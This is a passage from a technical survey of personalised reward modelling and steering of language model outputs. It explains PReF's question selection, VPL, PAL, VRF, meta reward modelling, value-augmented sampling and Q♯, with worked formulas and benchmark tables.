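Some questions narrow down the weights much more than others. If PReF already has a good estimate of how much a user likes detail, another pair that differs only in detail teaches it little. The curvature of the loss at the current estimate λ̂ keeps track of this:

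H = ρI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Δφᵢ Δφᵢᵀ, where pᵢ = σ(λ̂ · Δφᵢ)

I is the identity matrix. A question adds curvature along the direction in which its two answers differ. It adds the most when the user is equally likely to choose either answer, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

High curvature means that the loss rises quickly as λ moves away from the estimate, so the answers leave little doubt in that direction. PReF expresses this as a confidence region, an ellipsoid around λ̂:

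(λ − λ̂)ᵀ H (λ − λ̂) ≤ ζ²

For any new pair, the weights in this region imply a range of possible reward differences. Writing (λ − λ̂) · Δφ as the product of H^½(λ − λ̂) and H^−½Δφ, the first vector has length at most ζ, and the product is largest when the two vectors point the same way. The reward difference therefore lies within

λ̂ · Δφ ± ζ √(Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ)

PReF asks the user about the pair with the widest range. Since ζ is the same for every pair, it only has to compare √(Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ), the length of Δφ as measured by H⁻¹. It picks the first question at random. After each answer, it refits the weights, updates H and searches the available prompts and answer pairs again.

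Suppose J = 2 and ρ = 0.1, and a user has answered four questions that each had a difference of 1 on the first base function and none on the second. The user chose the higher-scoring answer twice and the lower-scoring one twice, so λ̂ = (0, 0) and every p is 0.5. Each question adds 0.25 to the curvature in the first dimension:

H = diag(0.1 + 4 × 0.25, 0.1) = diag(1.1, 0.1)

The uncertainty is 1/√1.1 = 0.95 in the first dimension and 1/√0.1 = 3.16 in the second. A fifth question like the first four would score 0.95, and one whose two responses differ by 1 on the second base function alone would score 3.16. Asking the second kind would reduce uncertainty in the second dimension to 1/√0.35 = 1.69.

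The rule doesn't always choose the most informative question, because it leaves out the new pair's p(1 − p). With the same H and an estimate of (3, 0), the rule chooses a pair with Δφ = (1, 1), which scores 3.30, over a pair with Δφ = (0, 1), which scores 3.16. But the model gives the user a 95% chance of choosing the first answer in the (1, 1) pair, compared with 50% in the (0, 1) pair. A question shrinks the volume of the ellipsoid by a factor of √(1 + p(1 − p) Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ), which is 1.2 for the (1, 1) pair and 1.9 for the (0, 1) pair.

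The size of the confidence region is also less useful than its shape. Shenfeld and colleagues started from a region derived in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020), which isn't an ellipsoid because it measures curvature at each candidate λ. Measuring curvature at λ̂ instead gives the simple formula above, but the radius ζ in their proof then grows in proportion to e^J, which is about 400 for J = 6 and 3,000 for J = 8. A developer could not use a region that large to decide when to stop asking questions, but could still use it to rank them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cautions more generally that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are when the reward comes from a deep network. H also takes the base functions as given. If a user cares about something that φ doesn't measure, the ellipsoid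 still shrinks with each answer, but around weights that don't reflect that preference.

With simulated users, PReF performed as well after 15 questions selected by the rule as it did after more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison with people, who might find the selected pairs harder to judge or might answer less consistently.

Poddar and colleagues had tried a related idea a year earlier. They sampled sets of questions, chose the set whose answers would reveal most about the user, and asked all its questions at once. In simulated navigation and robotics tasks, this worked as well as asking random questions and needed half as many answers, but they did not test it on a language model. Because the set is fixed, later questions cannot adapt to the user's earlier answers, as they can in PReF, which selects questions one at a time.

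Another option is to ask only about the current prompt. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), the user compares candidate answers to that prompt until a stopping rule is met, then receives the final choice. The questions skip qualities irrelevant to the prompt, but the user has to compare answers for every reply, whereas PReF can reuse what it learns from its questions on later prompts.

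### Comparison with VPL and PAL

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with two other ways of representing a user. One was Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (VPL), in which an encoder summarises a user's choices in a latent code. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code. During training, the reward model predicts the user's choices from codes sampled from the distribution these define, and a KL penalty keeps that distribution close to a common prior. Computing a new user's code takes one pass through the encoder, with no fitting.

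*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses the ideal point, an idea from psychology. It places users and answers in the same space, where a user prefers whichever answer lies closer to their own point. Someone whose ideal is a moderately detailed answer will therefore rank both very short and very long answers lower. Each user's point is a weighted average of K shared prototypes, with non-negative weights that sum to one, so placing a new user means fitting only those K weights.

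The test used the simulated users in the Attributes dataset. All three methods used the same half-billion-parameter network and had the same number of tuning attempts. The results are averages over five random seeds.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77 ± 1.8% | 83 ± 1.6% | 85 ± 1.6% |
| VPL | 78 ± 1.8% | 80 ± 1.7% | 80 ± 1.7% |
| PAL | 56 ± 2.2% | 59 ± 2.1% | 61 ± 2.1% |

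It isn't clear what these percentages measure. Shenfeld and colleagues describe them in the text as AUC on unseen answers, but in the caption as win rates over the initial model's answers. The margins of error suggest they are win rates, because each is about the size expected for a percentage based on 2,000 comparisons. If so, the table measures how good a language model judged the final answers to be, not just how well each method predicted choices.

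PReF and VPL were level with five answers, and PReF was clearly ahead only with 20. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that a model reading examples in context has trouble using many of them. Poddar and colleagues envisaged a survey of two to eight questions, so their encoder may also be poorly suited to 20 answers. Extra answers pose no such problem for logistic regression, because each one adds a term to the loss.

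PReF ranks above PAL on Attributes but below it on PersonalLLM. In Lee and colleagues' PersonalLLM test, where each new user had supplied nine choices, PReF fell to 81.1% for new users, while PAL reached 89.3% and VPL 86.9%. PReF had an advantage on Attributes because its developers designed that data.

### The test with people

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT, although the histogram of individual results in their appendix covers 25. The base functions came from the simulated users of Attributes, so the volunteers' answers only had to determine the weights.

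Each volunteer saw 30 prompts with two answers each and could choose either answer or neither. PReF selected the first 15 questions to learn the volunteer's weights. The other 15 were the test, which used randomly chosen prompts and paired GPT-4o's default reply with a personalised version of it. The volunteers didn't know that the session had two parts.

Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't train GPT-4o or adjust its token probabilities, so they personalised its reply by choosing among revisions. They told GPT-4o to revise its own reply many times, each time in a style with randomly chosen traits, such as "formal" and "concise". PReF then picked the revision with the highest reward under the volunteer's weights. To keep the comparison fair, they requested a single short paragraph for both the default reply and the revisions.

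The personalised answers had a win rate of 67%, counting ties, with a 95% interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. This is evidence that the whole procedure beats GPT-4o's default answers for this group, even with base functions learned entirely from simulated users. Some volunteers chose the personalised answer nearly every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of traits may not have included anything the indifferent volunteers cared about.

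The width of the interval also points to large differences between people. It extends 9.6 points either side of the average, compared with about 4.5 if all 420 comparisons were independent. If the calculation treats each volunteer as one observation, individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 12 points with 15 comparisons per person.

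However, the study doesn't show that the volunteers' own weights caused the improvement. The winning answer differed from the default in three ways: GPT-4o had revised it, PReF had selected it from a large pool, and the selection used that volunteer's weights. The revision alone might improve an answer for any reader. Selection could also help without being personal, because the traits in Attributes include pairs such as polite and rude, engaging and unengaging, or confident and uncertain. Most people would prefer the same trait in each of these pairs, so PReF would learn similar weights for them. The volunteers also had similar backgrounds, which makes shared tastes more likely.

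The missing control is an answer picked from the same pool using another volunteer's weights. If that answer won just as often, the benefit would come from revision and the group's shared tastes. Any drop in its win rate would measure what the personal weights contributed. An answer picked using the average of everyone's weights would be a useful second control. The spread between volunteers can't replace either control, because people may differ in how much they like revised answers.

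### Weights from a distribution over tastes

Two methods from 2026 are based on the observation that a few answers are more useful when combined with data from other users. Lee and colleagues criticise PReF and LoRe for estimating each user's weights in isolation and for giving a single set of weights with no indication of how reliable it is. Their alternative, variational reward factorisation (VRF), keeps the weighted sum λ_u · φ but replaces the logistic regression with an encoder.

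For each of the user's choices, the encoder takes the language model's internal representations of the two answers. From their average and their difference, a small network computes a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ for each of 64 dimensions. VRF combines the choices so that more certain ones count for more:

μ_u = (Σ μᵢ / sᵢ²) / (Σ 1 / sᵢ²), and 1 / s_u² = Σ 1 / sᵢ²

In one dimension, two choices with means of 1 and 3 and variances of 1 and 4 give a combined mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.8.

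The user's weights then depend on how close this distribution lies to J learned prototypes, each with its own mean μ_j and standard deviation s_j and each paired with one base function:

d_j = (‖μ_u − μ_j‖² + ‖s_u − s_j‖²) / 64, and λ_uj ∝ exp(−d_j / T)

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, as in LoRe. With two prototypes at distances of 0.2 and 0.5, a temperature T of 0.1 gives weights of 0.95 and 0.05, and a temperature of 1 gives 0.57 and 0.43. Training spreads the prototypes apart and keeps users' distributions near them. A new user who has given few answers therefore gets weights shaped by tastes common among the training users.

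VRF also changes the training loss. It treats the J score differences for a pair as a distribution, with the user's weights as probabilities. The mean of that distribution is the usual reward difference λ_u · Δφ. Its variance v is large when the base functions that matter to the user disagree about the pair, and VRF moves the predicted probability towards one half accordingly:

P(u prefers y to y′ | x) ≈ σ(λ_u · Δφ / √(1 + πv/8))

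If two base functions with equal weights give differences of 2 and −1, the reward difference is 0.5 and v is 2.25, so the probability falls from 0.62 to 0.59. The adjustment makes training less sensitive to such pairs but never changes which answer the model ranks higher.

Neither s_u nor the variance v fully captures uncertainty about a person. Lee and colleagues want a user with varied tastes to have a wider distribution than one with consistent tastes, but two contradictory choices can leave s_u as small as two that agree. This is because each sᵢ comes from a single choice and the formula for s_u doesn't compare the means. The variance v is the same for a user who wants an equal blend of two qualities as for one whose weights are equal because VRF has little information about them.

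The full method reached 61.6% accuracy for new users on PRISM. When Lee and colleagues changed one part at a time, accuracy fell to 58.1% with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and to 58.2% without the term that spreads the prototypes, both below the 60.2% of a single shared reward model. Replacing the certainty-weighted combination of choices with a plain average lowered accuracy by only one point. The gains therefore depend more on how the base functions and prototypes are trained than on how each user's choices are weighted.

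VRF's probabilities were also better calibrated in most tests, meaning they were closer to how often people made each choice. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 8.4 percentage points for the shared reward model and 2.7 for VRF. In one of two tests on summaries of Reddit posts, however, the gap rose slightly with VRF, from 11.6 to 12.2. The comparison doesn't include PReF or LoRe, so it can't show whether distributions give more reliable probabilities than single estimates of the weights.

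### A learned starting point

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, deal with the default directly. Their method, meta reward modelling (MRM), learns a common set of starting weights λ₀ and adapts it to each user with one gradient step of size a. For the Bradley–Terry loss, a plain gradient step is

λ_u = λ₀ + a Σ (1 − pᵢ) Δφᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that λ₀ gave to the user's actual choice. Surprising choices move the weights more. If λ₀ = (1, 0) and the user makes a choice with Δφ = (−1, 1), that choice had a probability of only 0.27. With a = 1, the weights move to (0.27, 0.73).

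Training simulates this process on many users. For each user, it takes the step from λ₀ using 10% of their choices and measures how well the new weights predict the other 90%. It then adjusts both λ₀ and the base functions to improve those predictions. The aim is a starting point from which one step greatly improves the predictions, and this need not be the population's average weights.

MRM also gives more weight to users whose choices it predicts badly. In each batch, it sets a cut-off c between the users with higher and lower losses and multiplies each user's loss by σ((loss − c) / 0.5). A loss 0.5 above the cut-off is multiplied by 0.73 and one 0.5 below by 0.27, so users who are easy to predict still have some influence. Cai and colleagues found that focusing only on the hardest tenth of users to predict lowered overall accuracy without helping those users.

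Their main measure of success for difficult users is the average accuracy over the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy. For new users on PRISM, this was 37.9% with the full method and 37.2% without the extra emphasis. Both figures are below chance, but small test sets alone can produce scores this low. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. New users in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM have about nine test pairs each, so these scores don't prove that some people have tastes the models can't learn.

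### How much other users' data helps

Both groups tested their methods on held-out users. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 simulated users from PersonalLLM with nine choices each to learn from, 623 PRISM participants with about ten each, and 20 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 each. They averaged over five random seeds. Cai and colleagues used two base functions on top of a frozen reward model and averaged over 20 random splits of 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 Reddit annotators. The table gives held-out pairwise accuracy for new users. The two groups prepared their data differently, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

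| Method | PersonalLLM (VRF test) | PRISM (VRF test) | Reddit (VRF test) | PRISM (MRM test) | Reddit (MRM test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 90.5% | 60.2% | 60.4% | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 64.0% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 59.7% | 61.0% | 63.1% | 68.8% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 61.6% | 62.4% | – | – |
| MRM, older reward model | – | – | – | 64.9% | 69.5% |
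| MRM, newer reward model | – | – | – | 65.2% | 69.8% |

VRF's lead over the shared reward is 4.6 points for simulated users and 1.4 to 2.0 points for real people. PersonalLLM suits VRF unusually well because its most diverse users each nearly copy one reward model, and VRF's weights can likewise concentrate on one base function. On PRISM, VRF's lead over PAL, the next best method, was largest, at 1.9 points, when each new user had given only one answer, which is when information from other users should matter most.

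Part of MRM's best reported gain comes from using a newer version of the frozen reward model rather than from personalisation. Most competing methods use representations from the older version. With that version, MRM beats the shared reward by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.3 on Reddit. The newer version adds another 0.3 points on each.

Part of the remaining gain could come from better base functions or from the shared starting weights. When Cai and colleagues fitted each user's weights independently, without a learned start, accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%. Their reported component tests did not include a version that kept λ₀ and skipped the personal step. Accuracy rose as new users supplied more examples, though, so the step seems to contribute something. Cai and colleagues measured only how well MRM predicts choices and did not use it to generate text.

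A simpler way to handle scarce answers is to keep PReF's logistic regression but penalise a user's weights only for differing from the shared weights λ̄, much as *Personalize at Test Time* does for images. A new user would then start with average preferences instead of none, the loss would still have one minimum, and the rule for choosing questions would still work. Neither group used this version as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of their improvement requires an encoder or a learned starting point.

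## Value-augmented sampling: choosing each token by its expected reward

A reward model scores finished answers, but a language model writes them one token at a time. Best-of-N therefore generates N whole answers before using any score. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) introduced value-augmented sampling (VAS), which instead estimates how well an unfinished answer is likely to score and uses that estimate to choose the next token. The reward can be a user's personal sum λ_u · φ(x, y) or any other score for a complete answer. Han and colleagues began with rewards that were the same for everyone.

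### The value of an unfinished answer

Reinforcement learning treats text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token a, and the reward comes at the end. Two averages describe the prospects from a given point:

V(s) = the average reward if the base model continues from s

Q(s, a) = the average reward if the next token is a and the base model continues from there

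For a robot, the same action can lead to different states, because a wheel may slip. For text, adding a to s always gives the same new state, written s ⊕ a. The two functions therefore coincide:

Q(s, a) = V(s ⊕ a)

To find out what a token is worth, a value network can read the text with that token added. VAS then adjusts the base model's probabilities:

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(β · V(s ⊕ a))

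The steering strength β sets how much the values count. Suppose the base model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. With β = 2, the rule multiplies the probabilities by 1.49, 4.95 and 2.72. Rescaled to add up to one, they become 0.34, 0.56 and 0.10. The second token is now the most likely, although the base model gave it half the probability of the first. With β = 0 the probabilities don't change, and with β = 10 the second token's probability rises to 98%.

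### Training and using the value network

Han and colleagues keep the base model frozen. They sample answers from it, score each one with the reward model, and train a separate network to predict the score from every partial answer. In most of their experiments, this network was a 7-billion-parameter language model with a new output layer that gives a single number.

The simplest training target for a partial answer is the reward that the finished answer received. This target is right on average but noisy, since a good opening can have a bad ending. The network's own estimate one token later is less noisy, but it's wrong whenever the network is. Han and colleagues combine the two with an algorithm called TD(λ). Its λ has nothing to do with user weights, so it is written α here:

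G_t = (1 − α) · V(s_{t+1}) + α · G_{t+1}, with G_T = r(x, y)

G_t is the target after t tokens, and T is the length of the answer. Han and colleagues mostly used α = 0.95, which makes the final reward about a third of the target 20 tokens before the end, but less than 1% of it 100 tokens before the end. The network therefore learns about the openings of long answers almost entirely from its own estimates at later tokens. Results were slightly worse with α = 0, where only the last step's target uses the final reward directly.

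More training data made the network's value estimates more accurate, which improved the steered model's answers. Han and colleagues tested the network's estimates on partial answers that the base model had completed ten times each. As the training set grew from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the mean squared error fell from 0.85 to 0.68, and the average reward of the steered model's answers rose from 0.29 to 0.41.

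Reading the text once for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so VAS evaluates only the k tokens most likely under the base model and gives all the others the average of those k values. Without this average, the final probabilities would depend on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. In the three-token example, suppose VAS evaluated only the first two tokens and left the third token's probability unmultiplied. Its final probability would drop from 0.10 to 0.04. If every reward were 1 lower, which makes no difference to a Bradley–Terry model, the same omission would raise it to 0.24. When Han and colleagues left the average out, performance fell considerably.

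On one summarisation task with β = 5, evaluating k = 10 or 20 tokens worked better than evaluating 100 or 200. Han and colleagues suspect that a small k helps by keeping the output close to the base model's. Another possible reason is that the network's values are less reliable for tokens the base model rarely writes.

### Why learning Q directly worked worse

A network for Q could avoid the repeated reading by taking the text so far and outputting one number for each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary in a single pass. Han and colleagues tried this and got worse results.

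Each of those outputs has its own weights in the final layer, and training updates them mainly when its token occurs in the samples, so the estimates for rare tokens can be almost arbitrary. A value network is less affected because it reads the token as input, and the pretrained language model it is built on already has a representation of that token.

Several experiments supported this explanation. The training target for Q uses an average over possible next tokens, and calculating it exactly over the whole vocabulary worked much worse than using only the sampled tokens, presumably because the exact average included all the bad estimates. Restricting Q to the most likely tokens during generation helped a lot, but performance began to fall once the restriction allowed more than about 2,000 tokens. Han and colleagues also split Q into the value of the current text and a per-token adjustment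 that starts at zero, so that a rare token would default to the value of the text. Training the two parts separately gave their best version of Q, but it still performed worse than the value network.

A value network also doesn't depend on a particular vocabulary, because it scores text. This makes it easier to use a value network from one model family to steer a model from another.

### The single-reward experiments

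Han and colleagues tested VAS on 7-billion-parameter Llama models that they had first fine-tuned for each task. They mainly compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm that changes the language model's weights while also training a value function. They think PPO training is unstable because the value function has to be learned for a language model that keeps changing, whereas VAS estimates the values of a fixed model.

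The first test used SEAHORSE, a dataset of 96,000 summaries that people had rated on several qualities. The researchers trained a reward model for each of three qualities: whether the source supports everything in the summary, whether the summary captures the source's main ideas, and whether it is concise. GPT-4 then compared summaries from VAS with those from each alternative, and the table gives VAS's win rates.

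| Quality | Base model | PPO | PPO with tree search | FUDGE | Best-of-128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by source | 73.1% | 64.8% | 62.2% | 59.2% | 49.7% |
| Main ideas | 77.0% | 59.3% | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.3% |
| Conciseness | 74.9% | 56.2% | 54.0% | 58.8% | 49.2% |
| Average | 75.0% | 60.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 49.1% |

The close match with best-of-128 is the most impressive result, since VAS writes only one answer. In the conciseness test, PPO reached a higher conciseness reward than VAS, but GPT-4 preferred the summaries from VAS, which shows why reward alone is a poor measure. GPT-4 wasn't a neutral judge, though, because it was prompted to predict the choices of an imagined reader called Diana, who loves literature and is "a grammar freak".

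FUDGE, a 2021 method by Yang and Klein, is an earlier method related to VAS. It trains a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will have some property, then multiplies each token's probability by that prediction. In the summary test, FUDGE was trained directly on the human labels, without the reward model, so its lower rewards there are unsurprising.

The second test used Anthropic's HH dataset of about 161,000 conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. GPT-4 preferred VAS to DPO 55% of the time and rated it about level with best-of-128. PPO did badly, but Han and colleagues couldn't get it to train stably on this dataset despite trying three implementations and more than 20 settings, so the win over PPO is weak evidence for VAS. The comparison with DPO was also uneven, because DPO learned from the dataset's fixed pairs, while VAS could use a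 reward model to score any number of new answers.

VAS seemed to do less damage to other abilities than DPO did. In a comparison on multiple-choice medical questions, using versions of VAS and DPO with equal win rates on HH, the base model got 33.8% right, VAS 31.1% and DPO 25.9%, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation on varied subjects, the base model scored 3.38, DPO 3.91 and VAS 4.29.

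The value network can be much smaller than the model it steers. When a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the steered model won 68% of comparisons with the unsteered one on HH, though a larger value network did better.

VAS can also steer a model whose weights are private, as long as the provider reveals the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Han and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 to use a home-search tool this way. They collected its responses to 8,000 queries and trained a 1-billion-parameter value network on whether each response succeeded. At each step, they took the five most likely tokens from OpenAI's interface and picked the one with the best combined score. Success rose from 17.4% to 27.9% when the prompt only described the tool, and from 62.8% to 84.5% when it also included an example. A value network may help more when the base model already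 succeeds fairly often. This test measured task success and GPT-4 judged the others, so none of these results show that people liked the steered answers more.

### Is the rule optimal?

Han and colleagues present their rule as the solution to the usual RLHF problem of maximising reward while staying close to the base model. Their derivation starts from the fact that the gain in average reward from replacing π₀ with π equals the average total of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the tokens that π generates. They then find the best token probabilities for one state at a time, which ignores how the choice at one state affects which states come later. The derivation also produces a separate multiplier for every state, whereas VAS uses a single β.

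The exact solution for whole answers multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β · r), with β = 1/τ. The probability of a token is the sum over all the answers that begin with the text so far and that token, so the exact rule for tokens is

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · E[exp(β · r(x, y)) | s ⊕ a]

where the average is over the base model's continuations. VAS uses exp(β · E[r]) in place of E[exp(β · r)], and the two differ whenever the final reward is uncertain.

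Suppose β = 1, token A always leads to a reward of 1, and token B leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 1, so VAS multiplies their probabilities by the same amount. The exact rule multiplies A's probability by e¹ = 2.72 and B's by (e⁰ + e²)/2 = 4.19, which is 1.54 times as much.

The exact rule does more than favour risk, because it accounts for the steering that continues after B. VAS values B as if the base model will write the rest, but at the next step VAS will choose the continuation worth 2 with a probability of 88%, so B leads to an average reward of 1.76. That steering adds a KL divergence of 0.33, and subtracting it gives 1.43, the logarithm of 4.19. This quantity, (1/β) · log E[exp(β · r)], is called the soft value. It is the average reward under later steering, minus a penalty for the KL divergence that steering adds.

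The error is often small. If the base model gives A and B equal probability, VAS scores 1.22 on the RLHF objective and the exact solution scores 1.24. For small β, the soft value is approximately

E[r] + (β/2) · Var(r)

so VAS is nearly exact when the steering is gentle or when every continuation would score about the same. Han and colleagues do assume that the base model needs only small changes. Trouble comes with strong steering towards rewards that are rare but high.

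Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same rule independently in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, and explained more clearly what it solves. Their objective weighs the gain in value from the next token against the KL divergence at that token. The rule solves this objective exactly, but they note that the objective is more restrictive than the whole-answer one behind RLHF and DPO. In effect, the rule is optimal for steering a single token when the base model writes the rest of the answer alone.

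The value network can also steer the base model in blocks. The base model writes K versions of the next few tokens, the value network keeps the one it scores highest, and the process repeats. If a block covers a whole answer, this is ordinary best-of-N. Shorter blocks reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates.

### Repairing the rule

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) show in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that the exact rule for choosing tokens is to weight each partial text by the average, over its continuations, of the factor that multiplies the probability of a finished text. For the RLHF solution, that factor is exp(β · r). They generate many partial texts in parallel, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the rest, to correct for errors in the learned weights.

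Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the point to VAS and Controlled Decoding in *Q♯*. In their counterexample, the left branch always gives a reward of 0.1, while the right gives 1 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise. The expected rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so VAS goes left more often as the steering gets stronger. The exact rule starts to favour the right branch once β exceeds about 1.4. As β grows, it almost always goes right and then picks the path worth 1.

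Q♯ trains a network to predict the whole distribution of rewards that the base model's continuations would receive. From this distribution, it can compute E[exp(β · r)] for any β without retraining. Q♯ also changes the training data. The steered model writes the first part of an answer and the base model finishes it, so the network trains on the kinds of partial answer it will be given in use.

Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH), using a 1-billion-parameter network to steer 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The baseline in the table uses the same expected-value rule as VAS and Controlled Decoding.

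| Test and base model | Accuracy: base model | Accuracy: expected values | Accuracy: Q♯ | KL divergence: expected values | KL divergence: Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Q♯ was only 0.6 to 2.2 points more accurate than the baseline, but it stayed much closer to the base model. The formulas help to explain why. When a reward is either 0 or 1, the expected reward V is the probability of success, and the exact weight is 1 + V · (e^β − 1). Zhou and colleagues used β = 10 for Q♯, which gives a token with a 90% chance of success 1.8 times the weight of one with a 50% chance. The expected-value rule would give it 55 times the weight, and so would strongly favour one good option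 over another that was nearly as good. For large β, the exact weight is almost proportional to the probability of success, which is the rule FUDGE used in 2021.

On validation problems, a second round of data collection improved Q♯ by about one point. The network also did about one point better when it took each candidate token as input than when it predicted values for all tokens at once, in line with what Han and colleagues had found. A 1-billion-parameter network raised the MATH score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 60.6% to 63.1%.

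These results don't transfer directly to personal rewards. An answer to a mathematics problem earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, but a personal reward can take many values, so the network has to learn a full distribution instead of one probability. Exact weights also depend heavily on rare successes. In the two-branch example, more than a third of the time, all 20 sampled continuations of the right-hand branch would score 0, and an estimate based on them would miss the branch's advantage. Expected values are easier to learn, though they are less exact.

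Researchers now use both the soft value and the simpler expected reward. The soft value has become common in methods that train the language model itself. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates it for each prompt by averaging exp(r/τ) over the base model's answers, and *Advantage Matching* (2026) builds on an equation that links each state's soft value to those of the states that follow. Methods that steer a frozen model often keep the expected reward. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) derives its steering from expected future reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) groups VAS with other methods that add a weighted score to each token's log-probability, and introduces a way to balance reward against a safety cost that works with any of them.

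### Results with newer models

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) retested VAS in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 1-billion-parameter value network. On 300 HH conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge, VAS had a win rate of 68.5% against the base model, compared with 64.9% for FUDGE and 72.5% for DPO. Han and colleagues had found the opposite order for VAS and DPO. One likely reason for the difference is that DPO here learned from fresh answers scored by the reward model, as VAS did. The smaller value network may also have weakened VAS's results. With only 300 conversations, each win rate has a margin of about five points, so the gap between VAS and DPO could be due to chance.

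Liu and colleagues' own method, iterative value refinement (IVR), reached 77.5%. They attribute the weakness of VAS to its training data, which come only from the base model and so include few of the better answers that the value network is meant to steer towards. IVR samples four answers to each prompt and trains a value network on them. It then steers the model with that network, collects new answers and trains again. In a separate test on the same dialogue task, the average reward was about 2.7 with VAS, 2.8 with four samples per prompt and 3.1 with the second round added, so most of the gain came from training on steered answers.

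The second round also corrects part of the error in the VAS rule, because the new values take later steering into account. However, they leave out the KL penalty for that steering. In the example with tokens A and B, VAS gives B a value of 1, and a network trained on perfectly steered answers would give it 1.76. The soft value lies between them, at 1.43.

A value network trained on one model's answers can also steer other models. Liu and colleagues trained one on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used it to steer models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The average reward rose by 11.5 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 11.8 for the 3-billion and 12.8 for the 8-billion. A developer personalising a model could therefore replace the base model with a larger one from the same family without immediately retraining the value network.

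Even with the right formula, small errors in a value network can build up over a long answer. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. In a simplified version of one of their examples, two tokens are equally good at every step, but the network gives the first 10% too much weight. With β = 5, overestimating its value by 0.02 is enough to cause this. The model then picks the first token 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over ten tokens, that adds an average of a quarter of a pick, which is too little to notice. Over 1,000 tokens, it adds an average of 24 picks, which is more than the standard deviation of about 16. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distance from the correct distribution grows with the square root of the length, until the two distributions barely overlap.

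In another of their examples, the value network gives a good token a higher value only after the following token has been written. The candidates therefore all have the same value when one is chosen, and the network doesn't affect the choice.

At each step, their algorithm, VGB, either adds a token or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the values. It can therefore undo a bad choice even if the problem shows up in the values only later. If the errors in the weights stay within a fixed factor and the true reward is available for finished answers, VGB's output converges to the exact solution for answers of any length. However, the number of steps grows at least with the square of the length.

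Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small synthetic problems (strings of matching brackets and short Python test cases), where it generally reproduced the target distribution better than steering without backtracking. They didn't test it on conversation. With backtracking, a chatbot that shows its answer as it writes would have to delete words the user had already read, or show nothing until the answer was finished.

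## Combining value functions to suit each user

The values that steer VAS depend on the reward, and personal rewards differ between users, so it might seem that every user needs a separate value network. Han and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that values are linear in the reward. If V_j(s) is the average of φ_j over the base model's continuations, user u's value is

V_u(s) = E[λ_u · φ(x, y) | s] = λ_u1 V₁(s) + λ_u2 V₂(s) + … + λ_uJ V_J(s)

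The weights come out of the average because they are the same for every continuation. A developer can therefore train J value functions once, as separate networks or as one network with J outputs, and steer for any user with

π_u(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(β · Σ λ_uj V_j(s ⊕ a))

A new user needs no new value functions.

Ana and Ben again have weights of (1.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1) on detail and formality. Suppose the base model gives two tokens equal probability. The first leads to average scores of 0.8 for detail and 0.2 for formality, and the second to 0.2 and 0.6. Weighting the scores gives the two tokens values of 1.3 and 0.6 for Ana, and −0.6 and 0.4 for Ben. With β = 2 and the same value functions for both users, the steered model picks the first token 80% of the time for Ana and 12% for Ben.

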